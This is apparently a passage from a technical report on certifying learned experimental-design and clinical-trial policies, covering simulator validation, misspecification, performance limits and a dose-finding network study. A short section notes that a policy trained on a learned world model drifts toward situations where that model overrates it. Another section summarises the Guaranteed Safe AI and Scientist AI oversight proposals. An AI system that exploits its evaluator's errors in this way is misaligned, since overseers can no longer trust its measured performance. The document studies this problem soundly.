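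The input encoding is the code that turns a history into numbers for the network, including their units, scaling and order. Kerrigan and colleagues tested deep adaptive design on the source-finding problem. With one common architecture, policies trained with the current step number as an input gained about 14.3 nats, while those trained without it gained 5.7. A good choice of measurement depends on how many remain, and some networks do not easily infer that from the history alone. For the same reason, the planned length of the experiment has to stay fixed. A network trained for 30 measurements may use the first 20 to prepare for the last ten.

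If the policy makes random choices, the frozen description has to include the probabilities and the method of drawing from them. A developer who tests a random policy but always selects the most probable design in deployment has deployed a different policy. For language models, the description should also include the prompt and sampling settings. Training tends to produce deterministic policies because, as Rossa and colleagues note, a deterministic policy can always achieve the best average score. Making treatment assignments unpredictable, which FDA prefers in its draft, may therefore lower the score slightly.

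Narrowing a policy's allowed actions after training can make it perform worse, even when the change looks safe. In *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) took a trained source-finding policy and required each measurement to be close to the previous one, as with a slow-moving sensor. The restriction led to measurement histories that had not occurred in training, and the policy explored the area poorly. The same could happen if a hospital removed the highest dose from a dose-finding trial. Fewer patients might suffer toxicity, but the old estimates of the trial's error rate would no longer apply. To improve the restricted policy, Guo and colleagues add a planning program that searches ahead during the experiment, and this program then needs to be frozen too.

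Some policies choose from a randomly generated list of candidate designs. The method of generating the list is part of such a policy, so changing the method changes the policy even if the network's weights stay the same.

Basic deep adaptive design has no stopping rule, because every simulated experiment runs for T steps. Anyone who wants to stop early, for benefit or for safety, has to add a rule and test it together with the policy. Stopping on a significant result at the halfway point would raise the false-positive rate, just as it did in the two-look trial. A spending limit is also a stopping rule if the policy can choose between cheap and expensive measurements, because the policy then influences how much data there is to analyze.

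The final analysis deserves as much attention as the network that chooses the designs. Rossa and colleagues trained design networks and decision networks in pairs, then swapped the partners. The results became much worse, especially for the most accurate policies. A good policy concentrates its measurements near the sources, so the decision network learns to use the choice of measurement points as a clue. That clue becomes misleading when another policy collects the data. In the same study, even with the design policy unchanged, the mean squared error of deep adaptive design nearly doubled when the decision network had been trained on a different loss.

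When the analysis is learned, a certificate has to cover both the policy and the analysis. This applies to the inference network in *JADAI*, and to Ivanova and colleagues' critic if an experimenter uses it to interpret the results. A conventional test that is written down separately is much easier to freeze and check.

The software version includes the numerical libraries and the type of processor. Different processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different sums. Usually this doesn't matter, but if a policy rates two doses almost equally, a change in the last decimal place can reverse the choice. The developer can rerun the policy on a large set of stored histories on the deployment machine and check that its choices match those from the tests.

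Developers probably overlook missing and late data more than anything else on the list, because a simple simulator returns every result immediately. In the blood-sampling example, each patient receives the drug only after the previous patient's sample. Suppose the laboratory loses the third sample. The staff could repeat the measurement, leave it out, enter an estimate or stop. If they leave it out, the network has only two results when it makes its fourth choice. A network that infers the step from the number of results would act as if it were choosing for the third patient. If the step is a separate input, someone has to decide whether the counter advances after a lost sample.

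A late result can be entered at the end of the history or in its proper place. When each result depends only on the unknown quantity and the current design, the order of the history carries no information, and many networks for such problems are built to ignore it. A network for an epidemic or a chemical process does use the order, so the placement of a late result could change the next design it chooses. The developer has to program one response to each of these cases and include the gaps and delays in the simulated experiments.

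### One network or the procedure behind it

With all this fixed, the certificate covers one policy. A laboratory that changes its equipment or its list of compounds will want to retrain, and repeating the whole approval each time would be expensive. Developers may therefore want to certify the training procedure once and trust every network it produces.

Such a certificate would be a statistical claim about the networks the procedure produces, for example that at least 95% of them meet the error limit. The evidence would have to be a sample of networks, because the same procedure gives different results from different random starting points, as it did for Yuan. If a developer trains five networks and all of them pass, up to 45% of the networks the procedure produces could still fail, at the 95% confidence level. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 networks, all passing. At twelve hours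 each, the training budget in Kerrigan and colleagues' comparison, training them would take about a month on one machine, not counting the simulations needed to test them.

The procedure is also harder to define than the network. Kerrigan and colleagues conclude that a method's specification includes the architecture, the accuracy of the information estimate and the allocation of computing time. Even "train for twelve hours" is ambiguous, since a faster processor completes more updates in that time and produces a different network. Changing the prior, the simulator or the length of the experiment also changes the procedure, and these are the changes that make people want to retrain.

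The certified object should normally be the single frozen network used in the experiment, with its code and its analysis. Knowing that 95% of networks trained the same way are safe is weak reassurance to participants when the developer can test the one in use directly. Running that network through another hundred thousand simulated experiments usually takes little compute compared with training dozens more. One certificate can still cover many experiments if they all fall within its stated scenarios, since deep adaptive design trains a network once for repeated use. The exception is a policy such as *Step-DAD* (2025), which refines its network during the experiment, so the frozen object has to include the updating code.

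A record of the training procedure still helps a reviewer see which scenarios training covered, and so where to look for weaknesses. It also shows how many networks the developer tried. The simulations used to choose among those networks shouldn't count as the final test.

As a workable compromise for developers who retrain often, the regulator could approve in advance a fixed test that every new network would have to pass before use. The assurance then comes from the test, so the training procedure can change freely. However, repeated attempts raise the chance that an unacceptable network passes. If the test wrongly passes an unacceptable network 2.5% of the time, a developer who submits twenty such networks has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Repeated interim analyses create the same problem, and the correction is similar. The developer reports every attempt, and the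 test becomes stricter as the attempts add up.

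## Checking that the simulator is good enough

With a frozen policy and enough computing time, a developer can estimate an error rate for simulated patients to three decimal places. Repeating the simulation more times cannot show whether that estimate also holds for real patients.

A simulator needs little checking when the policy will run in the same kind of software it was trained in. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a network that beat champion human players at Gran Turismo, a racing video game. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then raced it without further learning. Simulations of patients or chemical reactions do not match the real thing this closely, so the developer needs evidence that the simulator is close enough.

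### Matching the evidence to the risk

FDA has published two documents on this problem, neither written for learned design policies. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, finalized in November 2023, covers models built from physics or physiology and excludes models learned purely from data. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, a draft from January 2025, covers AI models that supply evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under both, a model is credible only for a stated *context of use*, meaning what the model will do and which decision will depend on it.

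The context of use determines the *model risk*, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision would do. FDA's AI draft gives the example of a drug that occasionally causes a life-threatening reaction. A sponsor wants to use a model to identify low-risk patients, who could go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for observation. If the decision rests on the model alone, its influence is high, and a patient wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction away from medical help. The sponsor therefore needs strong evidence that the model is reliable.

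The draft has seven steps. The sponsor states the question, defines the context of use, assesses the risk, plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, reports the results with any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. If the model falls short, the sponsor can collect more data, add safeguards, change the model, narrow its use, or rely less on it by bringing in other evidence.

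For a learned design policy, the same simulator could pass in one setting and fail in another. If doctors review every dose the policy recommends, they may catch some of its mistakes. An unsupervised policy in an automated laboratory has more influence, but a wrong choice there may only waste reagents. An unsupervised policy that doses patients also has high influence, and its mistakes could seriously harm them, so its simulator needs the most evidence.

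Evidence that the simulator is good enough starts with *verification*, which means checking that the code does what its builders intended. For example, they can check that it reproduces the known error rate of a benchmark trial. If the simulator models a drug's movement through the body in small time steps, they can also halve the step size and see whether the results change.

*Validation* compares the simulator's predictions with real data that its builders did not use. It is difficult, especially for rare harms. Suppose a simulator predicts a dangerous side effect in 1% of patients, and none of the 60 patients in a validation study has it. That result is consistent with the prediction, but at the 95% confidence level it is also consistent with any rate up to about 4.9%. To rule out a rate above 1% at that level, the builders would need 299 patients with no cases. A simulator can therefore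 match the average patient very well even when its accuracy is unknown for the events that a safety limit is meant to control.

The builders must also quantify the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs. If 20 of 80 control patients responded in an earlier trial, the best estimate of the response rate is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 35%. A developer who simulates only a 25% response rate ignores this uncertainty. The choice of scenarios across this range belongs in the performance limits and test plan.

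### The diabetes simulator that replaced animal tests

The closest precedent for approving a decision rule based on simulator results comes from type 1 diabetes. People with this disease produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an artificial pancreas, a sensor measures glucose, and a program called a closed-loop controller uses the readings to set an insulin pump. Like a design policy, the controller takes a history and returns the next action. If it gives too much insulin, it can cause hypoglycaemia, a dangerously low level of blood glucose.

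In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the Universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing of these controllers. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, 2009) describes a system that simulates the whole loop by modeling the patient's metabolism, the errors of particular glucose sensors, and how particular pumps deliver insulin under the skin. Developers could therefore test a controller against faulty sensor readings as well as varying metabolism.

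The simulator came with 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. According to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, a later version uses 13 differential equations to describe glucose, insulin and glucagon (a hormone that raises glucose), and 36 physiological parameters to distinguish the virtual patients.

Visentin recounts in a doctoral thesis that researchers fitted the glucose model to data from 204 healthy people. The data included estimates of how fast glucose entered and left the blood, as well as its concentration. The researchers then altered the distribution of the model's parameters to represent type 1 diabetes. According to Kovatchev, the main evidence for the resulting simulator was that it reproduced the glucose swings researchers had observed after meals in people with type 1 diabetes.

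Simulation let developers test controllers much faster. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, reports that simulating one patient's day takes under two seconds, so developers could test a controller on all 300 virtual patients for a simulated day in under ten minutes. Guidelines from 2009, summarised on a Stanford Health Care page, recommended using the simulated population to test both how a controller adjusts its settings to a new patient and how it then manages that patient's glucose. A learned policy with a set-up phase would likewise need testing both during set-up and afterwards.

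Simulation also let developers try situations they could not ethically create in volunteers. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists sensor dropouts, large calibration errors, communication failures and meals that the patient doesn't announce.

Human trials still followed, because FDA had accepted the simulator only as a substitute for animal trials. *Diabetes Technology* states that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in people. It describes the simulator as a way to test extreme situations and the controller's stability, and to rule out approaches that don't work. One reason for this limit is that a sample of virtual patients can miss rare traits. If one person in a thousand has a physiological trait that makes a controller dangerous, there is a 74% chance that nobody in a random sample of 300 virtual patients has it. Simulating the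 same 300 patients a thousand times each would not add anyone with the trait.

Hypoglycaemia is the main acute harm that an insulin controller can cause, and the 2008 version of the simulator underestimated it, as *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports. In *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) present the revised version that the team submitted to the FDA in 2013. New studies had shown that insulin acts differently when glucose is already low, so the team added this effect and the body's release of glucagon in response to low glucose.

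The 2008 and 2013 versions also did not account for the time of day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. Real patients' sensitivity to insulin varies over the day, and their glucose often rises before dawn. In 2018, ten years after the FDA accepted the simulator, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues added both effects in *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*. They described the change as extending the simulator's domain of validity from one meal to one day.

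Exercise can lower glucose sharply, but the simulator still did not include it when *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* appeared. The paper therefore had to test its treatment on a different simulator, whose 99 virtual patients were based on data from 20 real ones.

None of this makes the 2008 decision a mistake. FDA had to judge whether a controller was safe enough to try on volunteers under medical supervision, and those trials would expose many of the simulator's errors before they could hurt large numbers of people. A certificate that let a policy skip supervised human trials would rest on the same kind of evidence, but without the trials to catch the simulator's errors. In 2008, a certificate of this kind that bounded hypoglycaemia would probably have been too optimistic.

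The diabetes precedent is also more favourable than the usual situation in learned experimental design. Many groups used the diabetes simulator and published its faults, and someone who wanted a controller approved could not adjust the virtual patients unnoticed. The developer of a design policy typically also writes the simulator, for one experiment, and few others ever examine it. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu acknowledge that their method does not address misspecification, where no setting of the simulator matches the real process, and list testing on physical hardware as future work.

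### How informative measurements can hide a wrong model

Misspecification is a problem for any experiment, but choosing measurements by their expected information can make it worse. The policy uses the model to predict which measurements will be informative, and those may be the ones that don't reveal the model's error.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) gives an example simple enough to work through by hand. The true relationship is a curve, y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², plus random noise with variance 0.1. The experimenter wrongly believes it is a straight line and may take ten measurements at any x between −4 and 4.

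For a straight line, the most informative places to measure are the two ends, because readings far apart give the most precise slope. Suppose the policy takes five readings at each end. The curve's height is −15 at x = −4 and 1 at x = 4, so the fitted line is close to y = −7 + 2x. The line passes through both groups of readings, and the residuals look like ordinary noise. At x = 0, the analysis predicts −7 ± 0.2 with 95% confidence, but the true value is 1.

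No test of fit on these ten readings could reveal the error, because a straight line can always pass through two points. A single reading at x = 0 would have differed from the prediction by eight units, about 25 times the standard deviation of the noise. The policy does not take this reading because, under the straight-line model, the middle is the least informative place to measure.

Some error is inevitable because a straight line can't fit the curve exactly. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the best line has a mean squared error of about 5.7. The line through the two ends has an error of 34.1, and the extra 28.4 comes entirely from where the policy measured. Tang and colleagues prove a general version of this split. Their formula has a third term for cases where the two kinds of error reinforce or offset each other, but it is zero in this example.

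They also tested several ways of choosing measurements when the model is wrong. In a source-finding problem with two sources and 30 measurements, the standard method's prediction error rose slightly under a misspecified model, and more data did not help. Their own method performed best on all three problems they tried. It favours measurements that resemble the conditions where people will use the predictions. It also trains a second model to fit the same data but predict differently from the first, and favours measuring where the two models' predictions differ. In the straight-line example, a curved second model could match the line at both ends and differ in the middle, so the method would favour measuring there.

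A model can also be wrong about the noise. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) compared methods on four problems, which were fitting a line (ten measurements), estimating how the body handles a drug (five), learning a person's preferences (ten), and finding two sources (thirty). When some readings in the source-finding problem were corrupt, the standard method explored badly and failed to locate both sources. With clean data, it clustered its measurements around them as intended.

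Their alternative gives surprising readings less weight, both when it updates its estimates and when it chooses the next measurement. In the main version, a reading's weight is proportional to 1/√(1 + d²), where d is its distance from the expected value in units that the experimenter sets. A reading three units away gets about 32% of the full weight. This helped most when outliers were common. In the drug problem, where each reading had a 50% chance of being an outlier, it often gave the best predictions. When the model was right, it performed worse than the standard method because it learned more slowly. The standard method still performed well in source finding with a slightly wrong noise model, so misspecification does not always noticeably harm results.

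However, giving less weight to surprising readings is risky for a certifier, because a reading far from the prediction may be the first sign that the model is wrong rather than the result of a faulty instrument. Barlas and colleagues found a mild form of this problem in the line-fitting task. When the true values lay far from the experimenter's initial guess, an existing rule for setting the weights treated good data as outliers and gave worse results than the standard method. The experiment's log should record surprising readings unchanged, however the analysis treats them.

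A learned policy can also fail even when the simulator could have produced the real data. *Step-DAD* trained a fixed policy to find a source in ten measurements, and the policy gained about 7.0 nats of information. It then tested the policy on sources whose positions came from a different distribution than the one used in training. As the two distributions moved apart, the policy's information gain fell to essentially zero. The physics of the signal had not changed, but the measurement histories were unlike any the network had trained on. A version that retrained itself during the experiment continued to gain information, although it still relied on the same model of the signal.

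Data from the policy's own experiments can leave a simulator's errors uncorrected because they don't show the results of actions the policy didn't try. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop that orders the quantity its simulator recommends and sells out. The shop learns that everything sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. If a model estimates each action separately, its estimate for an untried action remains the simulator's. The same argument applies to changes after approval.

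Parikh and colleagues consider a bounded experiment as a remedy. For a period announced in advance, the operator assigns actions at random to a sample of the shops and leaves the rest on the current policy. They also prove that if nothing is wrong with the simulator and the untried action is worse, every trial of it loses value. A laboratory may give up one measurement in ten to such checks. In a dose-finding trial, a patient could receive a dose that the policy ranks lower. Developers should therefore get as much of this evidence as they can from earlier studies, before they train the policy.

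### A simulated trial of tidied clinical records

Error sometimes enters when researchers prepare the data, before anyone builds a simulator. Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning methods are easier to use with data at regular intervals. Researchers therefore often divide records into equal time bins and average the data in each.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that trained treatment policies on past patient data. Of these, 43 used data resampled to regular intervals. Only three studies tested their policies in a human trial and two in a simulator. The other 45 relied entirely on historical data.

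Frost and colleagues first examined the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, looking for cases where a nurse or doctor saw a high glucose reading and then raised the insulin rate, typically 14 minutes later. Suppose the high reading comes at 10:20, the increase comes at 10:34, and the researchers use two-hour bins. They pair each decision with the average glucose from the previous bin so that it doesn't depend on later readings. The increase is then paired with the normal readings from 8:00 to 10:00, and the high reading appears to come after it. A policy trained on this record therefore learns from data in which glucose rises after insulin is increased.

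Binning reversed the order in this way in more than 70% of the cases, even with one-hour bins. This is about the rate one would expect, because two events 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance of falling in the same hour and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour period. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

To find out whether this matters for patients, the researchers ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients from the Virginia–Padova simulator. They modified the simulator so that the time between insulin decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. A moderately skilled network, acting as the clinician, generated ten million steps of treatment data. The researchers then trained policies with three standard algorithms on the original data and on resampled versions, repeating each combination 50 times. They tested the policies on six patients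 not used in training.

Policies were scored on how well they kept glucose in a safe range, with a heavy penalty for extreme levels. Policies trained on binned data scored up to 60% worse than those trained on the original data. With four-hour bins, a common choice in research on sepsis, all three algorithms did worse than the simulated clinician whose data they had learned from.

The usual check missed the problem. It trains another network on the same historical records to predict how well a policy would perform. For policies trained on binned data, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the clinician's, but the policies only matched the clinician or did worse. With the original data, the predictions were reasonably accurate.

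The size of the effect may differ in real hospitals. Frost and colleagues drew the decision times at random, whereas real staff return sooner to a patient who is getting worse, and their virtual patients had fewer kinds of measurement than real records. The simulator's shortcomings matter less in this comparison, since every policy was tested on the same virtual patients and only the training data differed. Anyone who builds a simulator from clinical records should therefore keep the actual times and check its predictions against unbinned records.

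### When the policy and the test share a model

Frost and colleagues' experiment measured a case of circularity. The binned records shaped both the policies and the network that evaluated them, so the network rated the policies as excellent. When the records were faithful, the same procedure gave a fair evaluation. A developer who sees only the evaluation cannot tell which case applies.

*Step-DAD* describes how training a learned design policy uses the model twice, first to generate artificial histories and then to score the information in them. A developer who certifies the policy on the same simulator uses the model a third time. A good result shows that training worked and that the code is consistent, but it cannot reveal an error that all three uses share, such as assuming that a side effect appears earlier than it does.

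The risk grows when the simulator is a *world model*, meaning one learned from data, and the same AI system provides both the world model and the policy. Training a policy to get high scores will push it toward situations where the world model overestimates its performance. A pharmacologist can dispute the assumptions in a hand-written simulator's equations, but a learned simulator is a second network that the reviewer can't read. Its mistakes may also match the policy's, because both were learned from the same records.

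Testing on a second simulator helps if it is different enough from the first. Some engineers design an insulin controller on a minimal model of the body and test it on a much more detailed one, while others have used the same model for both. The first practice is better, but two simulators can omit the same thing. A controller could pass on both the 2008 and 2013 versions of the diabetes simulator without ever being tested on a patient whose insulin sensitivity changed between breakfast and dinner. The most convincing check is still against real data, held by someone other than the developer and including actions that the policy would not have chosen.

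*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for approving AI systems in general. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In a simulation certificate, the simulator is the world model, the limit on errors is the specification, and counting failures in simulated experiments replaces the proof.

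An argument for this approach is that people can examine and correct an explicit model. Without one, a developer still relies on assumptions about the world, but those assumptions are hidden in test results and the network's weights. The framework also requires the world model to represent its own uncertainty, so the proof should hold across many possible worlds instead of one best guess.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) take that requirement further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would generate competing theories to explain the data, and answer questions by weighting each theory's predictions by how plausible the theory is. It could then estimate the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

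The straight-line experiment shows what such a system might add. Suppose the experimenter gives a 10% probability to the relationship being curved. After the readings at both ends, the straight-line and curved theories make very different predictions for the middle. A measurement there, which would be wasted if only the straight line were considered, could therefore provide up to 0.33 nats of information about which theory is right. This works only if a curve is among the theories included. If none of them resembles the truth, the system's conclusions can be as confident and as wrong as those from assuming a straight line.

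The critics' main objection is that the simulator may not be good enough. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies only to the symbols in a model, and that models of something as complicated as a human body are too incomplete for the guarantee to hold in the world. If so, even a flawless verifier would only replace doubt about the AI system with doubt about the world model.

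The diabetes simulator gives both sides some support. Because its equations were explicit, researchers could trace its failures to particular omissions and repair several of them without starting again, as the framework's supporters would hope. But the proof that Dalrymple and colleagues want would also have been valid in 2008, when the simulator's virtual patients did not have low glucose often enough. Researchers needed new measurements on real people to show that the equations were wrong.

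## Choosing performance limits and test scenarios

Even with a credible simulator, someone has to decide which simulated results count as a pass. An aim such as "protect the patients" is too vague to test a policy against, so it has to be turned into a measurable limit, for example that at most 20% of patients receive a dose above the highest safe one.

A certifier always needs more than one performance limit, because a policy can meet a single limit without being useful. A policy that stops every trial after three patients would meet almost any limit on harm, so the certifier also has to limit wrongful stopping, which means ending a trial even though a safe and useful treatment exists. Similarly, a limit on false positives has to be paired with a minimum power, because a policy that never reports an effect has no false positives. Results from a simple benchmark design show which limits are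 achievable.

The certifier should fix the limits before seeing any test results. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) computes trial policies that treat as many patients successfully as possible within limits on false positives and power. It chose those limits after trying several and looking at the results, settling on an average false-positive rate of at most 5% and power of at least 60% for a trial of 75 patients, and at most 7% and at least 77% for 200 patients. This is a sensible way to design a policy, but a certifier who did the same would end up with limits that fit whatever policy the developer submitted.

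The developer needs to know the limits and the final statistical test before training, because the best policy depends on them. Suppose half of patients respond to one treatment and 90% to another. The Wald test, which estimates the variability of each group separately, gives the most precise comparison when 62.5% of patients receive the first treatment. The score test pools the two groups to estimate variability, and the best share for it is 37.5%. *Revisiting Optimal Allocations for Binary Responses* (2025) derives this reversal and warns against using the Wald test's best allocation with the score test.

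The wrong target doesn't always matter so much. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) trained adaptive trial policies for two corrections for multiple testing, and swapping the corrections reduced the trial's value by only about 0.3%. But the best single-stage design for a regulator who simply acts on current beliefs was worth nothing under either of the actual tests. That design was to run no trial, presumably because those beliefs already favoured approval.

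### Worst cases and averages

A limit on false positives can take two forms. Let θ be the response rate shared by both groups when the drug does nothing, and let w(θ) be the weight that the experimenters give to each possible rate:

Worst case: P(false positive | θ) ≤ 5% for every plausible θ

Average: ∫ P(false positive | θ) w(θ) dθ ≤ 5%

A policy with a false-positive rate of 4% across nine-tenths of the plausible range of response rates and 14% across the rest exactly meets a 5% limit on the average. But the patients in a real trial have one response rate, and if it falls in the worse tenth, the trial's false-positive rate is 14%. The limit on false positives should therefore apply to the worst case rather than the average.

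Training makes the difference between the two larger. If a developer maximises power subject only to an average limit, the optimizer does best by allowing false positives wherever they add the most power, so training favours policies with a bad tenth. With no limit at all, maximising power can lead to very high false-positive rates. *A computational method for type I error rate control* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2025) cites a power-maximising assignment rule with a false-positive rate of up to 82.2% in a trial of 50 participants. In the paper's own simulations, which began by assigning six patients to each treatment, a rule of this kind reached about 15%. The peaks came at very high and very low response rates, where a small change in the estimates changes the allocation a lot.

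One remedy is to keep the rule unchanged and make the final test strict enough for the response rate that produces the most false positives. This keeps false positives under the limit, but every trial then faces that strict threshold, even if its response rates are far from the worst case. With 50 participants and response rates of 1% and 20%, the power-maximizing rule had 51% power under the best exact test, compared with 64% for equal groups. Baas and colleagues did better by including the limits in the optimization. They limited the false-positive rate to 4.5% on average and to 5% at each of 21 response rates, and required that on average at least half of the patients receive the better treatment. The resulting policy had about 70% power in the same case. With 250 participants, the gains were below one percentage point, and in one case power fell by three points.

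A limit on power is best set on the average, or as a minimum at one stated size of benefit. A worst-case limit across all sizes of benefit is impossible because power falls towards the false-positive rate as the true benefit approaches zero. Limits on trial size and duration are also best set on averages, because a bad result there wastes money and time but does not mislead doctors.

Harm needs limits both on average and in individual scenarios, because average harm can be low even if most patients do badly in a rare kind of trial. In an example from *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials*, the experimenters strongly believe that the old treatment works in 30% of patients and the new one in 60%. If the new one really works in only 20%, a policy optimized for their beliefs gives the better treatment to about 5% of the 200 patients. The paper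 reduces this risk by also requiring the policy to achieve 99% of the best possible result when all success rates are equally likely. This barely changes the expected number of successes under the original beliefs, which stays at about 117. The added constraint still applies to an average, so a reviewer would also want a limit for individual scenarios.

Harm can also vary between trials in the same scenario. Granholm and colleagues warn that assigning more patients to the treatment that is ahead can help on average but do worse in the worst case, because a trial may take a long time to recover from misleading early results. A certifier can limit how often trials go badly, for example by requiring that no more than 1% have over 15 toxicities.

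Some Bayesian statisticians doubt that trials need a limit on the rate of false positives (the Type I error rate). *Is control of type I error rate needed* (2023) points out that a purely Bayesian trial can use the same threshold however often the statisticians look at the data. If they must limit the Type I error rate, they lose this advantage, and frequent looks reduce power. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) covers the choice of success criteria for Bayesian trials, so the matter is open for trials in general. The argument against a limit is weaker for learned policies because it relies on trusting the model, and the policy was trained against that same model.

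### A dose-finding network against a certifier's limits

Yuan's November 2026 dose-finding study has enough detail to try this out. Yuan trained a Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to run trials with four, six, eight or ten doses. Each trial has six patients per dose level, or 24 to 60 in total, and the target toxicity rate is 25% or 30%.

Some of the simulated toxicity curves were steep, some had a plateau, and some were low or high throughout. In 10% of trials even the lowest dose was too toxic, and the right decision was to recommend none. The network earned one point for a right final answer and lost one for a wrong answer. In the penalised version it also lost 0.05 points per toxicity, so getting the answer right instead of wrong offset 40 toxicities. Training ran for 3,300 rounds of 256 trials each, about 845,000 trials in total.

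Yuan then tested the networks on 5,000 new scenarios from the same distribution. The networks came from five training runs at each of two learning rates (how far each update moves the weights). The four benchmarks were BOIN, i3+3 and mTPI-2, which compare observed toxicity with boundaries set in advance, and CRM, which fits a dose–toxicity model. All of them used the same final formula to recommend a dose.

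| Average result | Networks with penalty | Networks without penalty | Four benchmark designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 56–57% | 60–61% | 59–60% |
| Toxicities per trial | 6.5–7.0 | 9.1–9.8 | 8.2–8.4 |
| Patients above the safe limit | 18–19% | 32–36% | 27–29% |
| Recommended dose too high | 16–17% | 19–23% | 21–23% |
| Wrongful stopping | 2.1–3.5% | 0.4–0.8% | 0.7–0.8% |

Compared with the benchmarks, the penalised networks avoided roughly 60 toxicities for each correct dose selection they gave up. This is probably a good exchange if a later trial would detect a wrong dose after few patients had received it, but it may not be if hundreds would receive it first.

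Any limits set now come after the results, so they can only illustrate the method. Suppose a certifier had required no more toxicities than the benchmarks, accuracy within three percentage points of the weakest benchmark (at least 55.8%), and wrongful stopping in at most 1% of trials. The penalised networks would easily meet the toxicity limit but fail the stopping limit. They wrongly stopped trials about three to five times as often as the benchmarks did. Early stopping explains little of their lower toxicity. At the learning rate with the most wrongful stops, they wrongly stopped 3.5% of trials. That could account for at most about 0.3 of the 1.8 toxicities avoided per trial, so the rest must come mainly from more cautious dosing.

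Whether a network meets the accuracy limit would depend on the training run, and reporting only the five-run average would hide this. At the learning rate where accuracy averaged 56.1%, the average passes, but individual runs ranged from about 54% to 58%, so at least one network fails. Chance variation in the test scenarios does not explain this range, because with 5,000 scenarios the margin of error for each network is about 1.4 points. The wrongful stopping rate varied even more relative to its average, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points and an average of 3.5%.

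Adjusting the training did not remove the problem. When Yuan used batches of 1,024 trials instead of 256, toxicities fell to 5.8 per trial, but wrongful stopping rose to 4.4% and accuracy fell to about 55%.

The average also does not show that the penalised networks became less accurate as the number of doses rose. With eight or ten doses, they were less accurate than the benchmarks. A certifier who set a separate accuracy limit for each number of doses might approve a network for four-dose trials but refuse it for ten-dose trials.

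The comparison calls for caution because each benchmark figure comes from a single simulation run, and because the benchmarks had built-in rules for dropping toxic doses, while the networks had no safeguard outside the policy. Yuan also does not report how often each network tried the right dose at all, so it is unclear how many wrong answers came from the choice of doses and how many from the final formula.

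The largest gap is in the test scenarios. Yuan had planned, but not yet run, tests of the frozen network on five, seven and nine doses, different target toxicity rates, other trial sizes, delayed side effects and curves of other shapes. Even a network that met every limit above would therefore have passed only on scenarios like those it was trained on. Yuan presents the system as a research platform and does not claim it is ready for patients.

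### Why familiar scenarios are weak evidence

Testing on new scenarios from the training distribution checks that the network has not merely memorised the random draws it saw. But the mix of trials is the same, so whatever was rare in training is also rare in the test. If one scenario in 200 has an unusual toxicity curve and the network always gets it wrong, a test of 5,000 scenarios will include about 25 of them. Overall accuracy will fall by about 0.3 points, well inside the margin of error.

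This would matter less for a hand-written rule. Such a rule has not been repeatedly adjusted to the test distribution, so its mistakes are not especially likely to fall outside it. Training removes mistakes in scenarios that are common during training and leaves them in scenarios that are rare or absent. The same test score is therefore weaker evidence of performance outside the test distribution for a trained policy than for a hand-written rule.

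In an early study of learned trial designs, *Optimal adaptive allocation using deep reinforcement learning in a dose‐response study*, Matsuura, Honda and colleagues (2021) trained networks to divide 150 patients among five doses from 0 to 8 mg. Training used a million simulated trials but only three curves relating benefit to dose. They then tested the networks on 16 scenarios, which included stronger and weaker versions of the three curves, two new shapes and a drug with no effect.

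Most of the results held up, including those for one of the two new shapes. Two of the four networks did poorly on the other, an exponential curve on which the drug does almost nothing until the highest doses. One had been rewarded for identifying the type of curve and the other for estimating the curve accurately. Both tended to put extra patients on 0 and 2 mg, which helps tell the three training curves apart but probably reveals little about a curve that rises mostly between 6 and 8 mg.

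Matsuura and colleagues then added the exponential curve to the training set, and the network performed well on it without getting worse on the others. This was the right way to improve the policy, but good results on the exponential curve no longer show how the network handles a shape it wasn't trained on.

False positives needed a separate correction because none of the rewards included them. For the drug with no effect, the researchers had to lower the significance threshold from 0.025 to between 0.0165 and 0.024, depending on the network. The network trained for accurate curves needed the lowest threshold. They calculated these thresholds at a single noise level, so a certifier would have to check other noise levels.

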